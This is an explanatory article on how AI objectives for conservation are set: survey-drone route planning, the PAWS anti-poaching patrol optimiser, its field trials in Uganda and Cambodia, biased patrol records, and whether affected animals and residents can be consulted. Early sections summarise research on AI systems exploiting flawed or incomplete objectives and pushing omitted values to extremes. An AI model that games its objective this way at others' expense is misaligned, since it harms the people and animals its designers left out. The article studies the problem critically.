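# Setting objectives for AI when affected parties cannot be consulted: the case of conservation

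## What an AI objective is and what AI does in conservation

Conservation AI is the use of artificial intelligence to protect wild species and their habitats. Park authorities and conservation charities use it to recognise animals in photographs, count them from the air, follow rangers and collared animals on a live map, and work out where patrols should go. In each case somebody decides what the system should aim for, and many of those it affects have no part in that decision. Wild animals cannot state their interests, and often nobody asks the people who live near a protected area about theirs. AI researchers have studied the general form of this problem since at least 2014.

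### The basic terms

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build an AI system to maximise or minimise, together with any limits on how it may do so. For a program that identifies species in photographs, it might be the share of test pictures the program gets wrong, and for a survey drone, the ground covered in one flight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), calls this AI's "standard model", in which people fix a known objective in advance and the machine optimises it. A *reward* is the number a system receives for a particular action or result. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the objective is to collect as much reward as possible.

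Much of what people care about is hard to measure, so designers use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. The philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*: schools measure test scores because they care about education, and people count steps because they care about health. In a park, the number of snares found may be a proxy for poaching prevented. Proxies are useful because some decisions would have no measurable basis without them.

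The *principal* is the person or body whose goals the system serves, such as a park authority. An *affected party* is any person, group or sentient animal whose interests the system's actions help or harm. A *side effect* is a change the system causes that its objective does not account for. Side effects can be good, bad or neutral.

### Why an omitted feature counts for nothing

An optimiser ranks its options by the objective alone. If two options differ only in something the objective omits, they score the same. If ruining the omitted thing raises the score even slightly, the option that ruins it ranks higher. Leaving a feature out therefore has the same effect as declaring it worthless, even if the designer values it highly.

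Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some variables, the optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) treats this as a research problem called "negative side effects". Its example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, and it might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things in the room, including electrical sockets and walls, and listing them all may not be feasible.

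In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, all of which the principal values, but the objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are finite, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. If the system keeps raising its score until it settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

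The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for resources, and, as Neth points out, it describes where the process ends but not how fast it gets there. The principal is also not always worse off when an attribute falls to its minimum. In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of two features, happiness and beauty, and a resource limit prevents either from rising much above 4. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. Total value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises slightly, from 4, if both start at 2.

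Neth's own condition for harm is more useful in practice. Optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they are now if some feature the proxy omits is above its floor today, and every possible state with that feature at its floor would be worse than today's. Whether a park meets this condition is a value judgement, because somebody has to decide whether any amount of ground searched could make up for a valley where herds no longer breed.

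In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grant that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective are benign, and that a designer can typically patch any single failure after identifying it, but they argue that the possible failures are too numerous to list beforehand. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a highly capable system that maximises a fixed objective scoring only outcomes will end in catastrophe unless the objective contains at least a certain amount of information about the designer's preferences. They argue that this minimum is impractically large in complex settings. Under the same assumptions, simple or random behaviour is safe. The result therefore has little bearing on a survey drone that chooses among a few routes, because its behaviour is fairly simple. The drone's designers still can't list every possible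 failure beforehand, though. A park that adds a term for the herd may still have none for the vulture nest on the next cliff, or for the family cutting firewood below it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns things that the principal values but did not write down. An objective can also omit something that matters only to somebody else. A park authority with no interest in a herder's privacy could write out its own goals perfectly and still leave that privacy out. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding externalities, which are effects that fall on others, and add that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Neth likens unmentioned features to parties whose concerns go unrepresented in a negotiation. A principal who notices that they forgot something they value has a reason to correct the objective, unlike one who never cared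 about what was left out.

### A survey drone and a breeding herd

Take a drone that searches a reserve and plans its own route. It earns one point for each hectare it searches and loses one point for each per cent of battery it uses. Two routes are open to it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Route | Hectares searched | Battery used (%) | Score | Breeding herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fast and straight, over the herd | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 animals disturbed |
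| Higher, bending round the herd | 100 | 61 | 39 | none disturbed |

The drone takes the low route because it scores one point higher. It would do the same for a hundredth of a point, or if the herd were ten times as large, because the last column does not affect the score. If both routes had used the same amount of battery, the scores would have tied and the drone might have taken either, leaving the herd's safety to chance. Nobody had set a penalty for disturbing animals. Even a hundredth of a point per animal would have protected the herd, because the low route's score would have fallen to 38, below that of the other route.

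Published route planners have objectives of this form. *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (2025) describes a planner aimed at "maximizing area surveillance while minimizing the energy consumption" of the drone. The planner estimates energy from the distance flown and the amount of turning. Its objective has no term for disturbance to the deer, which is reasonable because GUARD is meant to drive them away. But a wildlife survey that used the same objective would also leave out disturbance to the animals.

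Jouannet Contreras and Figueroa-Flores (2026), in *Autonomous UAV Route Planning for Coverage Maximization in Environmental Monitoring*, report the first stage of a literature review. Of the 247 studies they retained, 196 mention covering an area, 96 mention energy, and 44 mention weather, uncertainty or changing surroundings. The measures they plan to extract include coverage, distance, energy, running time and robustness, but not disturbance to animals. This is weak evidence that the studies overlook disturbance, because a study may have measured something that isn't on the list, and the counts come from titles, abstracts and keywords. They will also record no-fly zones as a constraint, so a planner could avoid a herd if somebody knew where it was and drew the zone. More of the studies mention simulation (147) than field tests or real data (46), and simulated animals flee only if a programmer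 has included that behaviour.

Most conservation drones are less autonomous than the one in the example. They follow preprogrammed waypoints or a pilot flies them by hand, according to *The rising tide of conservation technology* (2025), a survey of anti-poaching tools. A pilot who sees the herd can turn the drone away, but planning software can do so only if its data include the herd and its objective takes the herd into account.

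### What conservation AI does

The most mature use of AI in conservation is recognising species. Camera traps, which take a picture when something moves in front of them, produce far more images than people can readily sort, and software now does much of the sorting. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* (Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, February 2025) describes automated recognition from such images as well advanced. Software can also recognise species by sound, and the program BirdNET identifies about 3,000 bird species from recordings, roughly a quarter of all bird species. The next step is to tell individual animals apart, which allows better estimates of population size. The objective of a recognition program is usually accuracy, and a wrong label can cause harm only when a person or another machine acts on it.

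Drones carry ordinary or heat-sensing cameras over several square kilometres in one flight. Conservationists use them to map land cover, count animals and look for poachers, logging and fires. Many countries require operators to keep the drone in sight, often less than 500 metres away.

A third group of tools brings field data together in one place. SMART (Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool) stores and analyses what rangers record on patrol. EarthRanger shows the live positions of rangers, vehicles and collared animals. *The rising tide of conservation technology* reports that together they run at more than 1,500 sites. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (March 2026) reported that the two would merge into a single product, SERCA, partly because many organisations were running both. These platforms also help managers plan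 patrol routes from records of past poaching and wildlife movements.

Some systems also act on what they detect. The platform wpsWatch analyses pictures from more than 3,500 connected camera traps and similar devices, sends alerts to rangers' phones, and can switch on lights, alarms and scent dispensers to keep animals away from people. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that a system that only makes recommendations has relatively little potential to cause harm, while one that controls things directly can do damage that people may be unable to correct in time. By that measure, a species classifier is relatively safe and an automatic siren is riskier. An alert that sends armed rangers to a location is harder to classify, because a person makes the final decision but may have little other information.

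### Who commissions, pays for and operates the systems

Large conservation organisations and their donors build or fund most of the widely used tools. Eight organisations, including the Wildlife Conservation Society, WWF, Panthera and the Zoological Society of London, developed SMART. Wildlife Protection Solutions, another of the eight, runs wpsWatch and gives it free to conservation users. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, built EarthRanger. Some funding is public. The European Union helps fund solar-powered EarthRanger control rooms in the Bili-Uélé reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo, as African Wildlife Foundation's *Seeing the Unseen* describes.

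So the principal is rarely a single body. A donor in Brussels, a charity, a software team in Seattle and a park manager may each shape what one system counts. Local people are mostly involved later in the process. *The rising tide of conservation technology* lists communities among the users of camera traps, drones, tracking devices and reporting apps, but for live surveillance of human activity and the analysis of poaching data it lists only rangers, managers, analysts and specialists. Staff of the organisations that make EarthRanger, SMART and wpsWatch helped write the paper, so it is a good guide to what the tools do but a limited one to how well they work. It reports, for instance, that no figures exist for how much listening devices have improved Panthera's patrols in Guatemala and Honduras.

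There are exceptions. In West Arnhem in northern Australia, Warddeken rangers run camera traps and work with researchers on how AI should fit into their monitoring, according to Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026). In Nepal, forest communities have long listened for the alarm calls of deer and monkeys that signal a nearby tiger, and developers built an AI warning system based on that knowledge. The system has stalled for lack of support, according to Mongabay's *AI tiger-warning system rooted in local knowledge stalls for lack of support* (November 2026). One stalled project proves little about funding in general, but this kind of project mainly benefits people other than the usual funders.

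### Hopes and risks that conservation scientists name

The paper by Reynolds and colleagues is a horizon scan, a structured way of polling experts about what may be coming. Eighteen conservation scientists and nine AI specialists proposed 104 ideas, scored them privately for likely impact and likelihood of success, discussed a shortlist and settled on 21. The 21 include identifying individual animals from pictures and sound, detecting whales through existing seabed fibre-optic cables, monitoring fishing boats for seabird deaths, and predicting where people and wildlife will come into conflict. The panel made informed guesses about which ideas were promising but did not test any of them, and it says different experts might have chosen a different set.

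The same panel feared that funders would favour AI projects at wealthy institutions over fieldwork, and that field skills would decline. One of its central concerns was "AI colonialism", in which data would flow from the Global South to train models in the Global North, and instructions on how to manage land would flow back. It also warned that software built far away might flag rule-breaking and trigger enforcement without accounting for local circumstances, and that governments could use wildlife-tracking tools to monitor people.

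Chris Sandbrook, a geographer at Cambridge, thinks the field has been too optimistic about AI. In *Beyond the Hype* (December 2024), he accepts that AI could make conservation work faster and open up new kinds of it, but he warns of misuse, biased training data, heavy demand for energy, land and water, and the danger that enthusiasm for AI distracts from other action. He also expects the largest effects to come from outside conservation. In the University of Cambridge's *To save nature, AI needs our help* (2025), he suggests that AI might help nature by letting farmers grow more food on less land, or harm it by lengthening lives in rich countries where each person's environmental footprint is already high.

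Most of these worries concern people, institutions and biodiversity as a whole. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* comes closest to the problem of setting objectives when it notes that there is "little oversight of whose values or interests" the design of such systems reflects. The individual animals that drones monitor get less attention. The horizon scan's section on negative consequences considers poachers who might use tracking tools to find rare species, but does not mention disturbance by the monitoring equipment.

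## What an anti-poaching objective counts and what it leaves out

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) predicts where in a park poachers are likely to set snares and uses the predictions to plan ranger patrols. Researchers introduced it in 2014, and teams at several universities have developed it since. Its designers have published the objective as a formula, along with counts from field tests, so anyone can check what the system rewards. The formula has no term for lawful visitors whom patrols stop, and the quantity it contains is only loosely related to how many animals survive.

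PAWS belongs to a family of models called *green security games*, which apply game theory to protecting wildlife, forests and fisheries when there are too few guards. They developed from security games, in which a defender spreads limited guards over many targets and an attacker responds. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) notes that earlier work on security games dealt with cities, particularly counter-terrorism. The main change for parks was to learn poachers' behaviour from records of past poaching instead of assuming a perfectly rational attacker.

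### From patrol records to a patrol plan

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole process, which starts with the patrol records in SMART. Rangers carry GPS units and record the animals, people, campsites, cut trees, snares, cartridges and carcasses they see. The designers divide the park into cells of one square kilometre and the year into three-month periods. For each cell and period, they estimate how many kilometres rangers covered, then label the cell 1 if the rangers found any sign of poaching and 0 otherwise. Meeting someone gathering honey does not count as a sign of poaching.

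A machine-learning model then learns to predict the label from features of the cell, such as slope, forest cover, animal density, and distance to rivers, roads, patrol posts and villages. People who live near the park therefore enter the calculation either as poachers or through the distance to their villages, which helps to predict poaching.

The model must also account for poachers' reactions to patrols. One of its inputs is the patrol effort in the cell during the previous period, because poachers may avoid places where rangers have recently been. For planning, the designers assume that each cell has one poacher, who decides whether to set snares based on how heavily rangers patrol it. PAWS predicts this decision from past data instead of calculating the poacher's best move.

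Finally, a solver divides the available patrol effort among the cells. Each patrol must start and end at a patrol post and spend at least one time step in every cell it enters. The solver assigns probabilities to different routes instead of choosing a fixed route, which poachers could learn to avoid (*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security*, 2025).

### The payoff for one cell

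The rangers are the "defender" in the game. They receive a payoff of 1 for each attack they detect and nothing otherwise, so their expected payoff for a cell is a probability:

*U*(*v*) = *a*(*v*) × *d*(*v*)

Here *v* is the cell, *a*(*v*) is the probability that poachers set snares in it, and *d*(*v*) is the probability that rangers find the snares if they are there. Both depend on *c*(*v*), the patrol effort in the cell. The planner chooses *c*(*v*) for each cell to maximize the sum of *U*(*v*) over all cells. The total effort must equal *T* × *K*, where *T* is the length of one patrol and *K* is the number of patrols.

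In this formula, an attack counts the same whether the snare was set for an elephant or a wild pig. Other green security games use different payoffs. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* suggests the number of animals in the park as the defender's payoff. In the conservation experiment of *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026), a cell's value is its elephant count, derived from the tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Other species in the cell add nothing to its value. None of these payoffs accounts for burdens on lawful forest users.

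Xu and colleagues did add one further term, for uncertainty. They lower the payoff of a cell where the model is unsure of its prediction:

*U*(*v*) = *g*(*v*) − *β* × *g*(*v*) × *ν*(*v*)

*g*(*v*) is the model's estimate of *a*(*v*) × *d*(*v*), the chance of a detected attack. The uncertainty *ν*(*v*) and the caution setting *β* both range from 0 to 1. If *β* is 1, a cell with a predicted chance of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.5 is worth only 0.15. The designers added this penalty for uncertainty because they understood rangers to prefer patrols that were more certain to find snares. Designers can therefore add a term to the objective when somebody asks for one, and rangers were able to ask.

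### A park with three cells

Suppose a park has three cells and four ranger-days to divide among them. In this invented example, one ranger-day in a cell gives a 50% chance of finding any snares there, two give 75%, and three give 87.5%. For simplicity, poachers do not react to patrols. Cell A lies beside a village whose residents hold permits to collect firewood and honey, and rangers stop an average of four of them a day. Rangers stop one lawful visitor a day in cell B and none in cell C.

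| Cell | Chance of snares | Payoff from 1 day | From 2 days | From 3 days | Lawful users stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, by the village | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 4 |
| B, the waterhole | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 1 |
| C, the far ridge | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0 |

Each extra day in a cell adds half as many expected detections as the day before, so the planner can assign the days one at a time, each to the cell where it adds the most. The first goes to A (0.300), the second to B (0.250), the third to A (0.150) and the fourth to B (0.125). A first day in C would have added only 0.100. The best plan is two days in A, two in B and none in C, with 0.825 expected detections and ten stops of people doing nothing wrong.

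If the objective subtracts 0.03 for each stop, it treats about 33 stops as equal to one lost detection. The deduction is 0.12 for a day in A and 0.03 for a day in B. The second day in A is then worth 0.03, while the first day in C is still worth 0.100, so one day moves from A to C.

| Days in A, B and C | Expected detections | Stops | Score with no cost | Score at 0.03 per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
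| 2, 2, 0 | 0.825 | 10 | **0.825** | 0.525 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.775 | 6 | 0.775 | **0.595** |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.465 |

The new plan gives up 6% of the expected detections and avoids 40% of the stops. It was also available under the first objective, but that objective gave no credit for avoiding stops. The plan changes once the penalty for a stop exceeds 0.0125 detections. Above 0.0625, it sends no rangers to cell A, although that cell has the most poaching. The park can't find the right penalty by arithmetic alone, because it depends on how much harm a stop does and how the park ought to weigh residents against animals.

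A real park would also need to estimate the number of stops. SMART already lets rangers record sightings of people, so some parks may have the data. But rangers may not record every conversation with a woodcutter, even if they record every snare.

### What the field tests measured

The first tests took place in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), rangers first went to two rarely patrolled areas that the model rated as hotspots. A second test covered 27 areas that the model rated as either high or low risk, and ran for eight months. Xu and colleagues call the first test inconclusive because it had no control group, and point out that only 9% of the areas in the second were high-risk.

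They then ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. In both parks they picked areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, sorted them into high, medium and low predicted risk, and did not tell the rangers the risk level of each area. The Murchison Falls areas were blocks of two by two kilometres. In Srepok, 72 rangers patrolled 15 blocks of three by three kilometres, five from each risk group. The table gives the number of cells in which rangers found poaching, out of those they patrolled.

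| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

Rangers found the most poaching in the high-risk group every time, and the differences were statistically significant in both parks. The Cambodian result is stronger because in Srepok's first trial the effort per cell was similar across the groups, yet the gap remained. In Murchison Falls the rangers walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk cell and only 2 to 2.5 kilometres in each of the others, and rangers who walk further find more snares. Per 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells. That comparison is somewhat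 biased against the model, because a cell counts only once however many snares it holds, but it leaves little evidence that the model could tell high from medium risk there. Xu and colleagues see the extra walking as a sign that the rangers' own judgement agreed with the model.

The best-known figure from these tests is also the weakest evidence for PAWS. In the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the 200 or 300 they said they removed in an average month. No group of rangers worked without PAWS that month for comparison. The number of rangers in the sanctuary had more than doubled since 2016, and the test began in the dry season, when rangers can cross rivers that block patrols for part of the year. Xu and colleagues warn that factors other than the model may have affected the results of the first Queen Elizabeth test, which also used historical averages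 for comparison.

Another of their headline results is that allowing for uncertainty increased the detection of snares by 30% on average. They calculated this figure by comparing a plan that allowed for uncertainty with one that did not, scoring both on the objective that the first plan was built to maximise, so the first plan could not have scored lower. The 30% is the average difference between the plans on that measure, not an increase in the snares that rangers found.

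All four trials tested the predictions. None compared PAWS's patrol plans with the rangers' own plans, and none measured whether fewer animals died.

### Where these systems stand in 2025 and 2026

Parks got risk prediction before they got route planning. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next?* (2020) reported that the next version of SMART would include risk maps but that the planning feature was not ready. An exact route was of little use to rangers, who rarely kept to one path because they followed clues such as trampled grass. SMART's account of a field visit to Belize describes PAWS as a beta version offered for testing with SMART 7.

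Newer research has mostly improved the predictions. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WildFlow, which first estimates where poaching happens and then separately estimates how likely rangers are to notice it. On past records from the two Ugandan parks, WildFlow beat the best rival method by 7.0% and 10.2% on a standard measure of how well a model picks out the cells where rangers found poaching. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, often did about as well as the modern neural networks in the comparison, which Kong and colleagues attribute to small and noisy data. More powerful AI may not help much here because it cannot replace missing patrol records.

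In August 2025, field pilots of WildFlow in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park were still at the planning stage. The pilots would fix the flaw in the earlier Ugandan test by keeping patrol effort similar across the risk groups. Kong and colleagues say they will add the tool to SMART only if the pilots give conclusive results.

Many parks struggle to use the records they already have. Mongabay reported in March 2026 that SMART now runs at 1,200 sites in more than 100 countries, but a research director at the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala told the outlet that very few people analyse the data it collects. Managers at Kafue National Park in Zambia use SMART and EarthRanger to track 49 patrol teams, according to Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching, but it's changing how rangers work* (2025). Parks use this kind of software every day, but systems that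 go all the way from prediction to an optimised patrol plan are still mostly research projects.

### Records show poaching only where rangers went

A label of 0 can mean that there was no poaching or that nobody found it. Suppose two cells each have a 50% chance of containing snares in any given period. When snares are present, rangers find them 80% of the time in the first cell, which they patrol heavily, and 20% of the time in the second, which they patrol lightly. The records will show poaching in 40% of periods in the first cell and 10% in the second. A model that treats every 0 as an absence of poaching will rate the first cell four times as risky, and a planner that relies on the model will send even more patrols there.

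The designers have worked on this problem for years. PAWS trains a set of models on different parts of the data, leaving out more and more of the zeros from lightly patrolled cells, because those zeros are the least reliable. WildFlow estimates detection separately for the same reason. When Kong and colleagues removed that estimate, accuracy fell in every year they tested. In the last year, it fell from 0.423 to 0.290.

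These corrections work only where rangers have patrolled at least occasionally, and many cells in all three parks that Xu and colleagues studied had no patrols on record. The uncertainty term can also make these gaps worse. In Murchison Falls, the model's predictions were most uncertain in the south-east, which has few patrol posts and few large mammals. A cautious plan sends fewer patrols there, so the next year's records will be thin there too. Xu and colleagues note that managers could instead use the uncertainty map to send patrols where data are missing. That would mean fewer detections now but better predictions later, and an objective that counts only this season's detections leaves out the later benefit.

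The bias also affects people. If rangers have always patrolled near one village and seldom near another, the records will make poaching look more common near the first. More patrols there will lead to more stops and probably more arrests, even if poaching is equally common around both.

### Detections stand in for animals saved

Xu and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as maximising the number of snares that rangers remove, "corresponding to animal lives saved". Elsewhere they say, more carefully, that each snare represents one animal *potentially* saved. The link is plausible because a removed snare can't catch anything, but some snares would never have caught an animal, others would have caught several, and a poacher can replace the wire cheaply.

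Poachers can also move. Kong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which stronger patrols reduced poaching in one cell but shifted the risk to neighbouring ones. If a patrol removes ten snares and the poacher sets ten more across the river, the detection count rises by ten but the animals are no safer.

The gap is clearest for deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* gives the aim of PAWS as maximising the deterrent effect of patrols while minimising their cost, but the published payoff counts detections, so it gives no credit for poaching that patrols prevent. Suppose light patrols leave a 50% chance of snares in a cell and find them 60% of the time. The payoff is 0.30, and there is a 20% chance that snares stay in place. If heavy, visible patrols cut the chance of snares to 10% and find them 90% of the time, the payoff falls to 0.09, even though the chance that snares stay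 in place falls to 1%. Maximising detections would therefore mean choosing the light patrols, even if the heavy ones cost no more.

A payoff based on the number of living animals, as in *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security*, would avoid this. But animals are harder to count than snares, and their numbers also depend on rain, disease and births. Detections are available after every patrol, but some crimes are easier to detect than others. According to SMART, the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize has no snaring, and its main problems are illegal logging and hunting with guns. The PAWS team called this "a whole new set of challenges".

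### Pérez-Ortiz's map of the wider system

The faults described so far concern a single season. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, looks at what AI-assisted enforcement might do over many years. She proposes "planet-centered AI", in which designers treat the health and limits of ecosystems as constraints from the start. Before building a model for a real problem, they would map the wider system it will affect and write down how they expect its output to lead to the result they want. An appendix applies this approach to surveillance and patrol planning against poachers.

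Such projects, she argues, usually rest on an unstated chain of reasoning in which better detection leads to less poaching, and less poaching leads to the recovery of the species. Her map adds four feedbacks that could weaken or reverse it:

- Poachers adapt to better detection by moving elsewhere, becoming more skilled or turning violent.
- Surveillance and force cost the park the trust of local communities, whose cooperation it needs in the long run.
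- Visible success attracts funding, which may crowd out conservation work led by communities.
- Militarised enforcement provokes attacks on rangers, and the attacks then justify more militarisation.

Pérez-Ortiz bases her map on argument and did not collect data to test it. The map gives no sizes or speeds for the feedbacks. She says that research on militarised conservation has documented all four extensively. However, that research does not show how much an AI system adds to the effects armed patrols with paper maps would have had anyway. The evidence that poachers move is the easiest to connect to patrol planning, because it comes partly from patrol records. The Srepok test at most illustrates the funding feedback. Xu and colleagues report that after two months their partners at WWF were "thrilled by the results" and eager to use PAWS in other parks, but nothing suggests that a community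 project lost money as a result.

The map still helps judge the objective, because it shows how leaving residents out could defeat the park's own aims. In the three-cell example, a stop harmed only the person stopped. If residents tired of being stopped also cease to report snares, *d*(*v*) falls in later seasons and the park loses detections. Neither a planner with a three-month horizon nor a fixed penalty of 0.03 per stop would account for that loss.

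Pérez-Ortiz lists outcomes that an evaluation should track over time, including species recovery, trust in the park, violence against rangers and civilians, and who gains and who loses. She accepts that many of these are hard to measure, and she does not offer a better formula. She also wants designers to compare an AI system with simple rules of thumb and with using no AI. The comparison with no AI seems the most practical of her demands for PAWS, since a park could plan half its patrols with the software and half without it, then compare the numbers of snares, complaints and, eventually, animals.

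### The designers' case for better-aimed patrols

PAWS's designers start from a shortage of rangers. Srepok had 72 rangers for 4,300 square kilometres, or about 60 square kilometres each, and poachers had already killed off its tigers, the last of which was seen in 2007. Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, write that most conservation areas lack money, staff and equipment, and that without more it is critical to make the best use of what they have. Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019) makes the same argument about overstretched rangers. On this view, when rangers spend an hour in an empty valley, animals elsewhere in the park lose the protection that hour could have given them.

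The Cambodian trials support part of this argument. Rangers found no poaching in the low-risk blocks, despite covering similar distances there, so they could probably have spent much of that time better elsewhere. Better targeting might also spare some residents of low-risk areas from being stopped. Whether residents gain overall depends on where the patrols go instead. If the high-risk cells are next to villages, as cell A is, the number of stops will rise.

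The designers also stress that people make the final decision. Lily Xu, who helped lead the work, told SMART that PAWS is meant to give rangers and managers "additional insight to augment their expertise". Srepok's manager set criteria for the test areas, such as closeness to roads, and a manager who knows that a village collects honey in June can send fewer patrols there that month. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the manager knowing about the harvest and caring about the people who collect the honey, and the risk map gives the manager no information about the harvest and no reason to consider those people.

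Xu, Rolf and their co-authors, who include several people behind PAWS, concede that AI can "inadvertently serve to reinforce existing power structures" and say that conservation measures should be equitable to the communities they affect. Equity in this sense is compatible with efficiency. A park short of rangers has good reason to target its patrols, and it can still do so with a penalty for stops in the formula. In the three-cell park, adding that penalty meant one fewer detection in twenty patrol rounds.

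## Parties that cannot be asked and parties that are not asked

The penalty of 0.03 detections per stop in the three-cell park was invented, and a real park would need a source for its figure. It could ask the woodcutters in cell A, who live beside the cell, but it could not ask the herd under the survey drone. Although both are missing from the objective, a park that treats the two omissions alike will probably guess at what the woodcutters could have told it.

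### What counts as asking

A park has consulted a party only if four conditions hold:

- *Reach*: somebody can put the question to the party.
- *Understanding*: the party can grasp what is at stake.
- *Safety*: the party can answer without fear.
- *Influence*: the answer can change the decision.

Public meetings often give the people who attend no influence over the decision. If a warden reads out next season's patrol routes and takes questions, the villagers hear the plan but cannot change it.

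| Party | What fails | Why | Can the park fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Understanding | They react to a drone but cannot grasp a survey plan | No |
| Future people | Reach | They do not exist yet | No |
| Isolated peoples who avoid contact | Reach | Contact can bring fatal disease, and they have refused it | Not without harming them |
| Residents who fear arrest | Safety | An honest answer may be a confession | Often |
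| Women represented only by male village leaders | Reach | The park talks only to the leaders | Yes |
| People suspected of poaching | Safety and influence | They risk prosecution, and officials discount what they say | Partly |

The women's case is the easiest to fix but also easy to overlook, because park managers can truthfully report that they consulted the village. Around Corbett Tiger Reserve in India, women gather firewood in forest where camera traps can photograph them. If a headman who never gathers wood speaks for the village, he may not think to mention this.

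Suspected poachers are the most awkward case. PAWS includes them only as opponents whose behaviour it predicts. Some are innocent, and the guilty still have an interest in a fair hearing and in not being shot. They may also know things that park managers don't, such as whether people are hunting to eat or to supply a trader. Managers can ask them, take their answers seriously and still decide against them.

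### Estimates that fill a gap and estimates that hide one

Someone has to estimate the interests of a party that cannot be consulted. The estimate for a breeding herd may be poor, but leaving the herd out amounts to estimating that it has no interests.

The park could have asked the woodcutters, but it uses an estimate instead. Suppose an analyst bases the penalty for stops on recorded complaints. Villagers made two last year, so the analyst concludes that stops hardly bother them and sets the penalty at 0.001. The plan doesn't change until the penalty reaches 0.0125, so patrols carry on as before. But the objective now has a term for residents, so anyone who checks it will conclude that the designers took residents into account, whereas without the term they could have seen that residents were left out.

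The analyst's figure could also only set how much a stop counts against the system's other goals. Residents might have asked rangers to keep out of a burial ground altogether, which calls for a hard constraint, a limit the system may not cross whatever the gain. They might have asked for no patrols during the June honey harvest, or for rangers who speak their language. An analyst estimating the harm from a stop would be unlikely to discover any of this, having already decided what to measure.

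There is still a reasonable case for estimates. Meetings favour the loudest people, some residents may exaggerate in the hope of compensation, and an understaffed park may not have the money for interviews. A careful estimate based on research in similar villages could be more accurate than a badly run meeting. These are good reasons to use estimates alongside residents' answers and to record which is which, but they are weaker reasons not to ask at all, because residents who aren't asked also lose a way to object. They can't point to an answer that the park ignored, and they may not even know that there is an estimate to dispute.

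Two cases test the distinction. The first is a woman who collects honey near cell A without a permit. When an interviewer asks how patrols affect her, she is afraid and says they don't. She belongs with the parties that are not asked, rather than with the herd, which cannot answer, because the park controls much of what frightens her and could make it safer for her to answer. It could have an outside organisation do the interviews, keep no names, or promise not to prosecute people for gathering honey. Recording her "no effect" as data would be worse than leaving the entry blank. Until she can answer safely, the park will need an estimate, which it should label as temporary.

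The second is an isolated people living in a forest that the park wants to survey. They are capable of being consulted, and an official could walk to their camp, but outsiders carry infections to which they may have no immunity, so a visit could kill them. They therefore belong with the parties that cannot be asked. They move away whenever strangers approach, which is good evidence that they do not want a drone overhead. The park only has to estimate what this behaviour does not show, such as how far away a drone must stay to be out of earshot. Keeping drones out of their territory should be a hard constraint, because a large enough gain in hectares would outweigh any finite penalty for entering.

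Officials can also abuse the claim that a party cannot be asked. They can avoid talking to villagers by describing them as too frightened or too uneducated to answer. The people who would have to consult a party should therefore not be the only ones who judge whether consultation is possible.

### The all-affected principle

The *all-affected principle* is the democratic idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl stated the modern version in 1970. He thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because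 the results affected them so much. Dahl had governments in mind, but many later theorists also apply the principle to companies and philanthropic organisations, which would include conservation charities.

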